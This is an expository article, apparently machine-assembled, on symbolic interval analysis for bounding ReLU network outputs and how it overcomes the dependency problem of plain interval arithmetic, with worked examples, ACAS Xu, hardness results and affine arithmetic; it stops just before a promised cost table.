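# Symbolic interval analysis of ReLU networks and the dependency problem

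## What does it mean to bound the output of a ReLU network?

Symbolic interval analysis computes guaranteed limits on what a neural network can output while its inputs vary within given ranges. It belongs to neural network verification, a field that tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a region. Testing cannot do this, because the region contains infinitely many points and a tester can try only finitely many. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) motivate proofs by pointing out that a network may do well on a large sample and still fail on an input outside it.

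### The network, the input box and the exact range

A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer by a matrix of weights W, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer turns a vector x into f(Wx + b), where Wx + b is an affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. In a ReLU network, the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each coordinate separately and replaces negative values with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function, so it outputs Wx + b. Each coordinate of a layer is called a neuron, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

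Bollig's first example is a small network that computes the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output neuron adds the first two and subtracts the third. In any region where no ReLU switches between passing its input on and returning zero, the network computes an affine function, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

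The input box is the set of inputs in which each coordinate varies independently between a lower and an upper limit. For an image classifier, it might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph's by at most a small amount. For an aircraft controller, one coordinate might be an intruding aircraft's speed, ranging from 0 to 500 miles per hour. The exact range of a neuron is the smallest interval containing every value the neuron takes on the input box. Because a ReLU network is continuous, the neuron takes every value in this interval, including both ends.

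### From a bound to a proof

A sound bound is a computed interval guaranteed to contain the exact range. The interval may be wider than that range, and the excess width is called overestimation.

Suppose we want to prove that an output never exceeds 20 for any input in a given box. If the upper end of a sound bound is 19, the property holds. If the upper end is 22, the bound doesn't settle the question, because some input might produce 21, or the largest true value might be 16 and the rest overestimation. A sound bound proves a violation only if its lower end is above 20, which means that every input breaks the limit. Otherwise, proving a violation requires finding a specific input in the box that produces an output above 20 when the network is run on it.

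*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toy network that steers a drone. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's approach angle y, between 1 and 5. The steering angle it outputs should be at most 20. Naive interval arithmetic gives the bound [0, 22], which is sound but too loose to show whether this property holds. The exact range is [6, 16], so it does hold. Running the network at x = 6, y = 5 produces the maximum, 16, but sampling alone could not prove that no other input produces a larger angle.

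In Liu and colleagues' survey, a verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. A method that only computes sound bounds is sound in this sense but not complete.

### The rules of plain interval propagation

Plain interval propagation, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), is the way to get a sound bound that takes the least computation. It passes numerical lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, without recording how they were derived. It needs four rules.

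- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible.
- Multiplication by a constant k: the result is [ka, kb] if k is positive or zero, and [kb, ka] if k is negative, because a negative factor swaps the ends.
- ReLU: [a, b] becomes [max(0, a), max(0, b)], because the function never decreases.

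For an affine layer the first three rules combine into a single recipe. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero, so that W = W⁺ + W⁻. If the layer's inputs lie between the vectors l and u, its weighted sums lie between

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The lower limit of a neuron's weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The upper limit of the sum uses the reverse. Each weight is used twice, so bounding the layer takes about twice as much computation as running it on one input.

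For a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 3y + 1), with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5] as before, the lower limit of the weighted sum uses the smallest x and the largest y: 2·4 − 3·5 + 1 = −6. The upper limit uses the largest x and the smallest y: 2·6 − 3·1 + 1 = 10. The ReLU turns [−6, 10] into [0, 10]. This bound is the exact range because x = 4, y = 5 and x = 6, y = 1 are both points of the box.

The method is sound for a network of any depth by induction, because if the true values entering a layer lie within their intervals, the rules guarantee that the true values leaving it do too. The rules are also exact when the operands vary independently, as the coordinates of the input box do. But the neurons of a hidden layer all depend on the same inputs, so the bounds for later layers may not be exact. Treating these neurons as independent causes the dependency problem, which produced the 22 in the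 steering example.

### Stable and unstable neurons

The bounds on a ReLU's input also show how the ReLU behaves on the box. If the lower limit is zero or more, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged and can be replaced by the identity. If the upper limit is zero or less, the output is always zero and the neuron can be deleted. The neuron is stable in both cases, and unstable if the limits straddle zero, as they do for the neuron just computed. Changing that neuron's bias from 1 to 8 would put the weighted sum in [1, 17] and make the neuron stable and always active, while a bias of −12 would put the sum in [−19, −3] and make the neuron stable and always inactive.

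Whether a neuron counts as stable in this sense depends on the computed bounds as well as on the neuron itself. If a neuron's input never drops below 0.5 but overestimation has pushed its computed lower bound down to −2, the neuron counts as unstable. Loose bounds therefore widen the final output bounds and also leave more neurons that the analysis must treat as if they could switch between active and inactive.

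*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, the standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The solver tightens its bounds as it runs, using the same separation of positive and negative coefficients. When the bounds alone don't determine whether a ReLU is active, the solver can work through both cases. Often, after it had done this for about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined the state of all the others.

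*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that uses Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to prove.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks are a common test case in this literature. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells an aircraft whether and how to turn when another comes near. Its developers had built it around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern on certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The resulting prototype consists of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

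Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The designers trained one network for each combination of a few fixed values of two other variables, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

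Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks. The first has the same form as the steering example: if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Most of the others involve comparisons between scores. For example, "clear of conflict" must never be the advice when the intruder is straight ahead. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove the first property for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four.

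The ACAS Xu set is still in use, and in the 2026 competition it supplied 186 instances (four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each). The time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and the faster tools settled many of them in about two seconds. Success on ACAS Xu is therefore weaker evidence for a method than it was in 2017, and the networks are very small by present standards, but they remain useful for comparing methods across the years.

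### Why nobody simply computes the exact range

Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is an affine function, and finding its largest value on the corresponding part of the box is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Only unstable neurons need to be counted, so k of them give at most 2ᵏ cases, but each additional one can double the work.

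Many of these combinations never occur on any input, but Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the explosion. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Finding a violation of a property is a problem of this form. NP-completeness means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but that a method which always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast general method is known.

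Their proof had two gaps. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that a component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 allowed every value between 0 and 1, and that the argument that solutions can be checked quickly did not limit how many digits a solution might need. They repaired both gaps, so the theorem stands, and also proved hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

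Their construction for that case extends directly to computing the exact range. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Each of the n variables becomes a network input between 0 and 1.

1. For each input x, two ReLUs compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). The sum is the distance of x from ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1.
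2. For each clause, one ReLU computes a penalty. For "A or B or not C" it is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). On inputs of 0 and 1 it is 1 if the assignment breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it.
3. The output adds up the terms from step 1 and subtracts the penalties.

The output is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero. Inputs that meet these conditions exist exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so computing the exact maximum output would solve 3-SAT.

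*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks only four neurons wide, provided they may be deep, so restricting a network's shape does not help much. Verification is easier when few ReLUs can switch. Sälzer and Lange show that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

These statements describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to analyze. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, a construction similar to the one in the original hardness proof, and four of the thirteen tools answered all 100 correctly. On the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million case distinctions across 41 networks, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

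Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also show that the obvious method of checking every linear piece of the function is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The number of pieces can grow as n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons each. For the dimensions of an ACAS Xu network, this expression equals 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

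A bounding method that always runs quickly must therefore overestimate without limit on some networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The theorems don't establish how large the overestimation is on networks that people train, or how much of it comes from the method's arithmetic. In the steering example, all of it comes from the arithmetic. Both hidden neurons are stable, so there is only one case to consider, but plain interval propagation still gives 22 instead of 16.

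## Why does plain interval arithmetic overestimate when paths meet again?

If x lies in [0, 1], the expression x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the ends of the two intervals, which don't show that both intervals describe the same number, so the result allows for the first x being 0 while the second is 1. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, uses this example to introduce the dependency problem, the overestimation that arises when a calculation treats repeated occurrences of one quantity as if they varied independently. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) point out in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* that subtracting any interval [l, u] from itself gives [l − u, u − l], which is twice as wide as the original interval although the true difference is zero.

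Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a very small network. Two neurons without ReLUs compute 2x and −x from the same input x, and a third neuron adds the results. The output is 2x − x = x, so its exact range on [0, 1] is [0, 1]. Plain interval propagation computes [0, 2] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 at the first neuron and 0 at the second.

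Repeating a variable doesn't always make the interval too wide. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for x + x, which is exact because both terms are largest at the same x. In 2x − x, increasing x raises one term and lowers the other, but the interval rules still add the largest values of both terms, which occur at different x.

Ramon Moore proved that the computed interval is exact if each variable occurs at most once in the expression. Walster gives the other conditions in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*: the expression must be rational, be over the ordinary real numbers, and not divide by zero. A single affine layer meets these conditions, since each input occurs once in each weighted sum.

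Two formulas for the same function can therefore produce different intervals. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) needed to prove that a quantity is never positive. On their small example, one formula gives [−5.75, 1.5], which is inconclusive because it includes positive values. A factored formula with fewer repetitions gives the exact range, [−5, 0], which proves that the quantity is never positive.

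### The steering example

Evaluating a network layer by layer is like evaluating a formula in which the same variables appear many times. Each neuron usually sends its output to every neuron in the next layer, and the layer after that adds the results. Paths that start at the same input or neuron and meet again at a later neuron are called reconverging paths. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so it has 50⁶ paths, or about 15.6 billion, from each input to each output.

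Wang and colleagues' steering network has only two paths from each input to the output. As before, the distance x lies in [4, 6] and the angle y in [1, 5]. The hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain interval propagation works as follows.

1. The first hidden neuron lies between 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and 2·6 + 3·5 = 27.
2. The second lies between 4 + 1 = 5 and 6 + 5 = 11.
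3. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
4. The output interval is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22].

Both hidden intervals are exact, so all of the overestimation comes from the final subtraction. An output of 22 requires the first hidden neuron to be 27, which happens only at x = 6, y = 5, and the second to be 5, which happens only at x = 4, y = 1. No single input meets both conditions. At x = 6, y = 5, the second neuron is 11, so the output is 27 − 11 = 16. The lower end, 0, is unreachable for the same reason, because it requires the same two points with their roles swapped.

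If we plot the two hidden values against each other, the input box becomes a thin parallelogram with corners (11, 5), (15, 7), (23, 9) and (27, 11). Plain interval propagation keeps only the rectangle around it, [11, 27] × [5, 11], which has twelve times the area. The output of 22 comes from the rectangle's corner at (27, 5), which is far outside the parallelogram.

When a slanted shape is enclosed in an upright box, interval analysts call the enlargement the wrapping effect. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) distinguishes wrapping from dependence as forms of overestimation. In a chain of affine layers, however, both terms describe the same loss, because the box is too large exactly when it allows combinations of values that the shared inputs rule out.

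### Adding up the paths

The size of the loss has a simple formula when all ReLUs are active. The formula is easiest to derive if we write each interval as a midpoint and a half-width, so that [4, 6] becomes 5 ± 1.

Suppose input j has half-width rⱼ and deviates from its midpoint by dⱼ, which lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. The weighted sum of neuron i deviates from its midpoint by the sum of Wᵢⱼdⱼ over all j. This is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as its weight, so the half-width of neuron i is the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ over all j. The half-widths for the whole layer are |W|r, where r is the vector of input half-widths and |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Biases shift the midpoints but don't affect the half-widths.

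For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, plain interval propagation applies this rule twice. But active ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so the network as a whole is a single affine map with the matrix W₂W₁. Applying the rule once to that map gives the exact result:

plain half-width = |W₂| |W₁| r

exact half-width = |W₂W₁| r.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding statement for any number of affine layers. The two expressions differ only in whether we take absolute values before or after multiplying the matrices.

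The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. The entry of W₂W₁ for a given output and input is the sum of the weights of all paths between them, and the corresponding entry of |W₂||W₁| is the sum of the absolute values of those weights. Positive and negative paths can cancel in the network, but both add to the width in plain interval propagation.

The paths of the steering network are:

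| Input | Half-width | Path weights | Sum of absolute values | Absolute value of sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 and −1 | 3 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 3 and −1 | 4 | 2 |

Multiplying by the input half-widths gives a half-width of 3·1 + 4·2 = 11 for the plain interval [0, 22] and 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 for the exact range [6, 16].

The ratio can be much worse when the paths nearly cancel. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with each variable in [−1, 1]. The x and y terms cancel, so the exact range is [1, 3], but plain intervals give [−5, 9].

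Plain interval arithmetic loses no precision if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, for two affine layers, plain intervals are exact on every input box if and only if this condition holds. Non-negative weights satisfy it, but they greatly restrict what a network can compute. Few other choices of weights do. With 50 inputs, 50 outputs and no zero weights, the combined matrix W₂W₁ has 2,500 entries, and the designer can freely choose the signs of only 99 of them. Nothing in ordinary training favours such a pattern, but training on the interval bounds themselves pushes networks towards it.

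The formula also covers neurons that are inactive throughout the box. Their outputs are constant, so we delete the paths through them and sum the rest.

### How the loss grows with depth

Suppose that a network has two inputs with half-width 1 and that every layer has the weight matrix

W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Each layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, plus biases large enough to keep every neuron positive, even according to the plain interval bounds.

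Every entry of |W| is 1, so each layer doubles the half-widths that plain interval arithmetic computes, and after k layers they are 2ᵏ. But if the first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the second computes a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, apart from biases. Every two layers therefore double each input, so the exact half-width is 2^(k/2) for even k.

| Layers | Plain half-width | Exact half-width | Ratio |
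|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

For even k, half of the paths from x₂ to the first output have weight 1 and half have weight −1, so x₂ has no effect on that output, but plain interval propagation still counts every path.

Random weights behave similarly to this matrix, which was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Krukowski and colleagues analyze random orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect space without stretching it. With n neurons per layer, each map multiplies the plain half-widths by about √(2n/π). Applying several orthogonal maps in a row is equivalent to applying one, so the exact half-width stays at about √(2n/π) however many there are. For six layers of 50 neurons, these formulas give plain half-widths of about 32,000 and exact ones of about 5.6. Since the maps contain no ReLUs, all of the difference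 comes from ignoring dependencies.

Mao and colleagues obtain a similar result for independent Gaussian weights, which are commonly used to initialize training. For two affine layers with 500 neurons between them, the average exact half-width is 5.6% of the average plain one. A sum of d terms with random signs typically grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. The ratio therefore worsens with the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. Adding ReLUs to the wide two-layer network improves the ratio by a factor of about √2, because about half of the hidden neurons are inactive and their paths drop out.

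In repeated calculations, the intervals can grow without limit even when the true values settle down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a digital filter that computes each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a small term from the input signal. Each step acts like another affine layer. In simulation the values settle near 14, but the interval for the tenth value is 117 wide, and by the 500th the width exceeds 10¹⁷⁰. The minus sign keeps the filter stable, but the −0.9 becomes +0.9 when calculating widths, so the widths eventually grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step.

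*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the same divergence in a simple recurrent network, which updates a stored state as it reads a sequence. At each step the network rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds an input of size at most ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero, but after t steps the interval box has half-widths of 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is more than 22,000ε at step 50.

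### What the ReLU's bend adds

In the steering and depth examples, every ReLU is active, so the function is affine on the whole box and the bend at zero does not contribute to the overestimation. Kern and colleagues accordingly treat the dependency problem and the approximation of the activation function as separate causes of overestimation.

The plain interval rule for a ReLU is exact for a single neuron, so it overestimates only when several such outputs are combined. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so its exact range for x in [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2] because it does not account for the fact that the two terms share x and only one of them can be positive at a time.

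This is still a dependency problem, but adding the path weights first no longer solves it. The total path weight is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so no single affine expression equals the output on the whole box. Enclosing the ReLU between straight lines keeps the calculation linear, but the gap between the lines and the true graph causes a separate loss of precision. This loss comes from the ReLU's bend and would exist even if the neuron's output were used only once, a case that plain intervals handle exactly.

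Lost dependencies alone can make the analysis count an always-active neuron as unstable. If we subtract 3 from the steering output and pass the result to another ReLU, the exact range of that ReLU's input is [3, 13], but the plain interval is [−3, 19]. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a related effect in optimization problems that contain a trained network as a set of constraints. The overestimation also accumulates from layer to layer there, and the solver must use a much looser linear approximation of the network.

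## How does simplifying an expression before bounding it recover the lost accuracy?

Plain interval propagation overestimates the range of 2x − x because it bounds 2x and x separately before subtracting. Simplifying the expression to x first gives the exact interval. Symbolic interval analysis does this for a whole network. It passes linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, adds up each input's coefficients where paths meet, and computes bounds from the resulting expression.

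### Two linear expressions per neuron

A symbolic interval is a pair of linear expressions in the network's inputs, one below and one above a neuron's value everywhere on the input box. Each expression may include a constant. If z(x) is the neuron's value at input x, then

lower(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ upper(x) for every x in the box.

The ends of a symbolic interval are functions of the input, rather than fixed numbers as in an ordinary interval, so they show how the neuron depends on the input.

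In the first layer, a neuron's weighted sum is already a linear expression in the inputs, so it serves as both ends. For later layers, Wang and colleagues use the following rule, in which W⁺ and W⁻ again hold the positive and negative weights:

new upper = W⁺ · upper + W⁻ · lower + b

new lower = W⁺ · lower + W⁻ · upper + b.

Symbolic interval propagation follows the same steps as plain interval propagation, but its bounds are expressions instead of numbers. A negative weight still swaps the lower and upper bounds. For example, if a hidden neuron h lies between x + y − 1 and x + y, then 3 − 2h lies between 3 − 2x − 2y and 5 − 2x − 2y.

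When the lower and upper symbolic bounds are equal for every neuron in a layer, they are also equal for the weighted sums of the next layer, because W⁺ + W⁻ = W. A stable ReLU keeps them equal. Only an unstable ReLU makes them differ, because no single linear expression can match its output.

### From an expression to a number

To concretize a linear expression is to compute its minimum or maximum over the input box. As with the weighted sums of plain interval propagation, the sign of each coefficient decides which end of that input's range to use. If the box has midpoints m and half-widths r, the expression a·x + c has the limits

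minimum = a·m + c − |a|·r

maximum = a·m + c + |a|·r,

which is the form that Liu and colleagues give. For 2x − 3y + 1, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], the value at the midpoint is 2 and the half-width is 2·1 + 3·2 = 8, so the limits are again −6 and 10.

The calculation also gives an input that maximizes the expression, which is the corner of the box given by the chosen ends. If the expression equals the network's output on the whole box, running the network at that corner reproduces the bound. If that bound violates the property, the corner is therefore a counterexample.

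The formula holds only when the inputs vary independently. If further linear constraints relate the inputs, finding the extreme values requires a linear program. Liu and colleagues describe this variant for Neurify. Neurify is a successor to ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built around symbolic intervals.

### The steering example

The steering network has the same input box, and its output should be at most 20. The symbolic calculation runs as follows.

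1. The hidden neurons have the expressions 2x + 3y and x + y.
2. Concretizing these gives [11, 27] and [5, 11]. Both intervals are positive, so both ReLUs are active and the expressions pass through unchanged.
3. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y.
4. Concretizing x + 2y gives 4 + 2·1 = 6 and 6 + 2·5 = 16.

The bound [6, 16] is the exact range, and it proves the property that [0, 22] left open.

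Step 2 produces the same hidden intervals as plain interval propagation, but we use them only to determine the state of each ReLU, and we pass the expressions to the next layer. If we passed the intervals instead, the output would be [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. The intervals don't contain the coefficients of x and y, so no terms can cancel. We therefore have to collect terms before concretizing.

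Keeping only one of the two expressions symbolic doesn't help, because a term can cancel only if both of its occurrences are still symbolic. If we keep 2x + 3y but replace x + y with [5, 11], the output lies between 2x + 3y − 11 and 2x + 3y − 5. The minimum of the first is 0 and the maximum of the second is 22, so the bounds are the same as before.

Simplifying recovers accuracy separately for each input. If we replace only the y in the second neuron with its range, the output becomes x + 3y − [1, 5], which gives [2, 20]. The two x terms have combined, so x adds 1 to the half-width instead of 3, but y still adds 8 instead of the 4 it would add if its terms had also combined.

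Simplifying recovers more accuracy as the network gets deeper. In the earlier network of repeated sums and differences, collecting terms gives bounds 1,024 times narrower than the plain interval bounds after 20 layers.

### Why the result is exact

After we collect terms, an affine expression has the form c + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, where each input occurs once. Each term aⱼxⱼ is largest at one end of the range of xⱼ. Since the inputs vary independently, one point of the box maximizes all the terms at once. The expression therefore reaches the upper bound we get by adding c to the largest values of the terms, and it reaches the lower bound for the same reason.

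If every ReLU in a network is stable, both ends of the output's symbolic interval equal the network's function on the box, so concretizing them gives the exact range. For two layers, this eliminates the gap between |W₂||W₁|r and |W₂W₁|r.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this exactness. SHAP values divide a model's prediction among its input features, and computing them exactly means considering every subset of the features. The paper's algorithm computes bounds for large groups of subsets and splits the groups until the bounds are tight. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is the same whichever other features are present. Linear bounds give that contribution without error, so the algorithm finishes in its first iteration.

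The argument for affine expressions is a special case of Moore's single-use theorem, which Walster traces to Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. The general proof works outwards from the innermost operations. If no variable occurs twice, the two operands of any operation share no variables, so every pair of values from their ranges occurs at some input. The interval rule for an operation returns the range over all such pairs, so it is exact at every step.

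Even when some ReLUs are unstable, Wang and colleagues' symbolic bound always lies inside the one from plain interval propagation. The largest value of a sum is never more than the sum of its terms' largest values, so keeping a sum symbolic for longer cannot loosen its bound. When an expression cannot pass through a ReLU, their method replaces it with a numeric interval, computed as in plain interval propagation but from bounds that are at least as tight.

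### Why linear expressions have no bad forms

For nonlinear expressions, simplifying is harder because it isn't always clear which form to aim for. pyuncertainnumber's *Interval dependency*, a page from the documentation of a Python library, evaluates three formulas for the same function with x in [0, 1]:

| Formula | Interval |
|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| 1/4 − (x − 1/2)² | [0, 1/4] |

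The exact range is [0, 1/4]. Only the last formula gives this range, because x occurs in it just once. Multiplying out x(1 − x) doubles the width of the interval. The last formula is exact only if squaring counts as a single operation. If we instead multiply x − 1/2 by itself, interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and the result widens to [0, 1/2].

The library can also get close to the exact range by splitting [0, 1] into small pieces and bounding x(1 − x) on each. With 5,000 pieces it gets [0, 0.2501], which is still slightly wider than the range from completing the square and evaluating once.

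Completing the square works for any quadratic in one variable, but some functions have no form that gives the exact range on every box. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta prove this for x₁³ − x₁x₂ in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. If x₁ ranges over [0, 1] and x₂ is fixed at a value between 1 and 3, the minimum is −2x₂√x₂/(3√3), which contains a square root. The usual interval operations, including whole-number powers, only do arithmetic on the endpoints of the input intervals and choose between cases. No sequence of them produces a square root, so no rewriting of the polynomial is exact on every box. Kosheleva and colleagues leave open which functions have an exact form in general and how to find it.

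Linear expressions don't require this search. Adding coefficients reduces any linear expression in x and y, however long, to c + ax + by, and the resulting coefficients are unique on any box in which both inputs vary. This form uses each variable once, so interval arithmetic always gives its exact bounds.

Simplifying an expression recovers accuracy by using the distributive law, ax + bx = (a + b)x, to combine terms that share a variable. Numbers obey this law, but intervals obey only a weaker version, which *Symbolic Interval Manipulation* (Czirbusz, 2013) states as X(Y + Z) ⊂ XY + XZ, so the factored form can be narrower than the expanded one. Symbolic propagation applies the law to the coefficients, where it holds exactly, before substituting any intervals.

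### Affine arithmetic

The idea is older than neural network verification. Moore formalized interval analysis in the 1960s. *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (Comba and Stolfi, 1993) proposed an alternative that tracks dependencies, for tasks such as ray tracing.

Affine arithmetic represents each quantity as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ,

where the coefficients are known numbers and each εᵢ is a symbol for an unknown value in [−1, 1]. Each symbol stands for one source of uncertainty. The range of the expression is x₀ plus or minus the sum of the |xᵢ|, which is the concretization formula again with half-widths of 1.

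For the steering network we write x = 5 + ε₁ and y = 3 + 2ε₂. The hidden neurons become 19 + 2ε₁ + 6ε₂ and 8 + ε₁ + 2ε₂. Their difference is 11 + ε₁ + 4ε₂, which ranges over 11 ± 5, or [6, 16], as before.

Two quantities that share a symbol depend on each other, and their coefficients determine how. The pairs of values they can take together form a zonotope, a set described by linear expressions in shared symbols. For the two hidden neurons, the zonotope is the thin parallelogram that plain interval propagation replaced with a rectangle. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) point out that identities such as 3x − x = 2x and (x + y) − x = y hold in affine arithmetic, apart from rounding, but fail for intervals. They also note that converting an affine form to an interval discards all information about how quantities are correlated.

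When an operation isn't affine, affine arithmetic uses an affine approximation and adds a new symbol whose coefficient is at least as large as the error. For products, Comba and Stolfi give a quick rule that keeps the linear terms exactly and bounds the quadratic part. This rule gives [0, 1/2] for all three formulas for x(1 − x) on [0, 1] when the square is computed as a product. Their more careful rule, which uses the exact range of the quadratic part, gives [0, 1/4] for all three. The choice of formula no longer matters in this example because the linear terms cancel in each one.

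The advantage over intervals grows as the input range narrows. In Stolfi and de Figueiredo's example, x(10 − x) with x in [3, 5], plain interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], five times as wide as the exact range of [21, 25]. Narrowing x to [3.9, 4.1] leaves that ratio at five. The quick product rule gives [21, 27] for the wider input, which is 1.5 times as wide as the exact range, and [23.79, 24.21] for the narrower one, which is only 1.05 times as wide. The remaining error comes from the quadratic term, which shrinks with the square of the input's width.

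Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic was an earlier attempt to carry dependencies along in this way. According to *Affine Arithmetic*, an online description of the method, Hansen's version merges approximation errors with the input uncertainties, whereas affine arithmetic gives the errors their own symbols, so that an error made at one step can cancel at a later one. ReluVal's symbolic intervals use two expressions in the inputs alone, with no error symbols, so errors from an unstable neuron that feeds several later ones cannot cancel in this way. On affine layers and stable ReLUs, affine arithmetic and ReluVal give the same bounds.

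### The algorithm in matrix form and its cost

For a whole layer, we can store the expressions as the rows of two matrices, L for the lower ends and U for the upper ones. With d inputs, each row has d coefficients and a constant, so a layer of n neurons needs two matrices of size n × (d + 1). In Liu and colleagues' version, the algorithm has these steps:

1. For the first layer, set L and U to the weight matrix W₁ with the bias vector b₁ attached as an extra column.
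2. Concretize the lower limit of each row of L and the upper limit of each row of U.
3. If a neuron's lower limit is at least zero, keep its rows. If its upper limit is at most zero, set both rows to zero. Otherwise, apply a special rule for unstable neurons.
4. For the next layer, compute W⁺L + W⁻U and W⁺U + W⁻L, and add the biases to the last column of each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the output layer, whose rows only need concretizing.

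Plain interval propagation stores two numbers per neuron, while this algorithm stores 2(d + 1). In every layer after the first, it also does d + 1 times as many multiplications, because it applies the weights to each column separately. The first layer needs no multiplications because its weights are already the coefficients. Concretizing adds comparatively little computation.

The overhead therefore depends mainly on the number of inputs. The table compares an ACAS Xu network with a handwritten-digit classifier that Wang and colleagues also tested, which has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs. The counts follow from the layer sizes.

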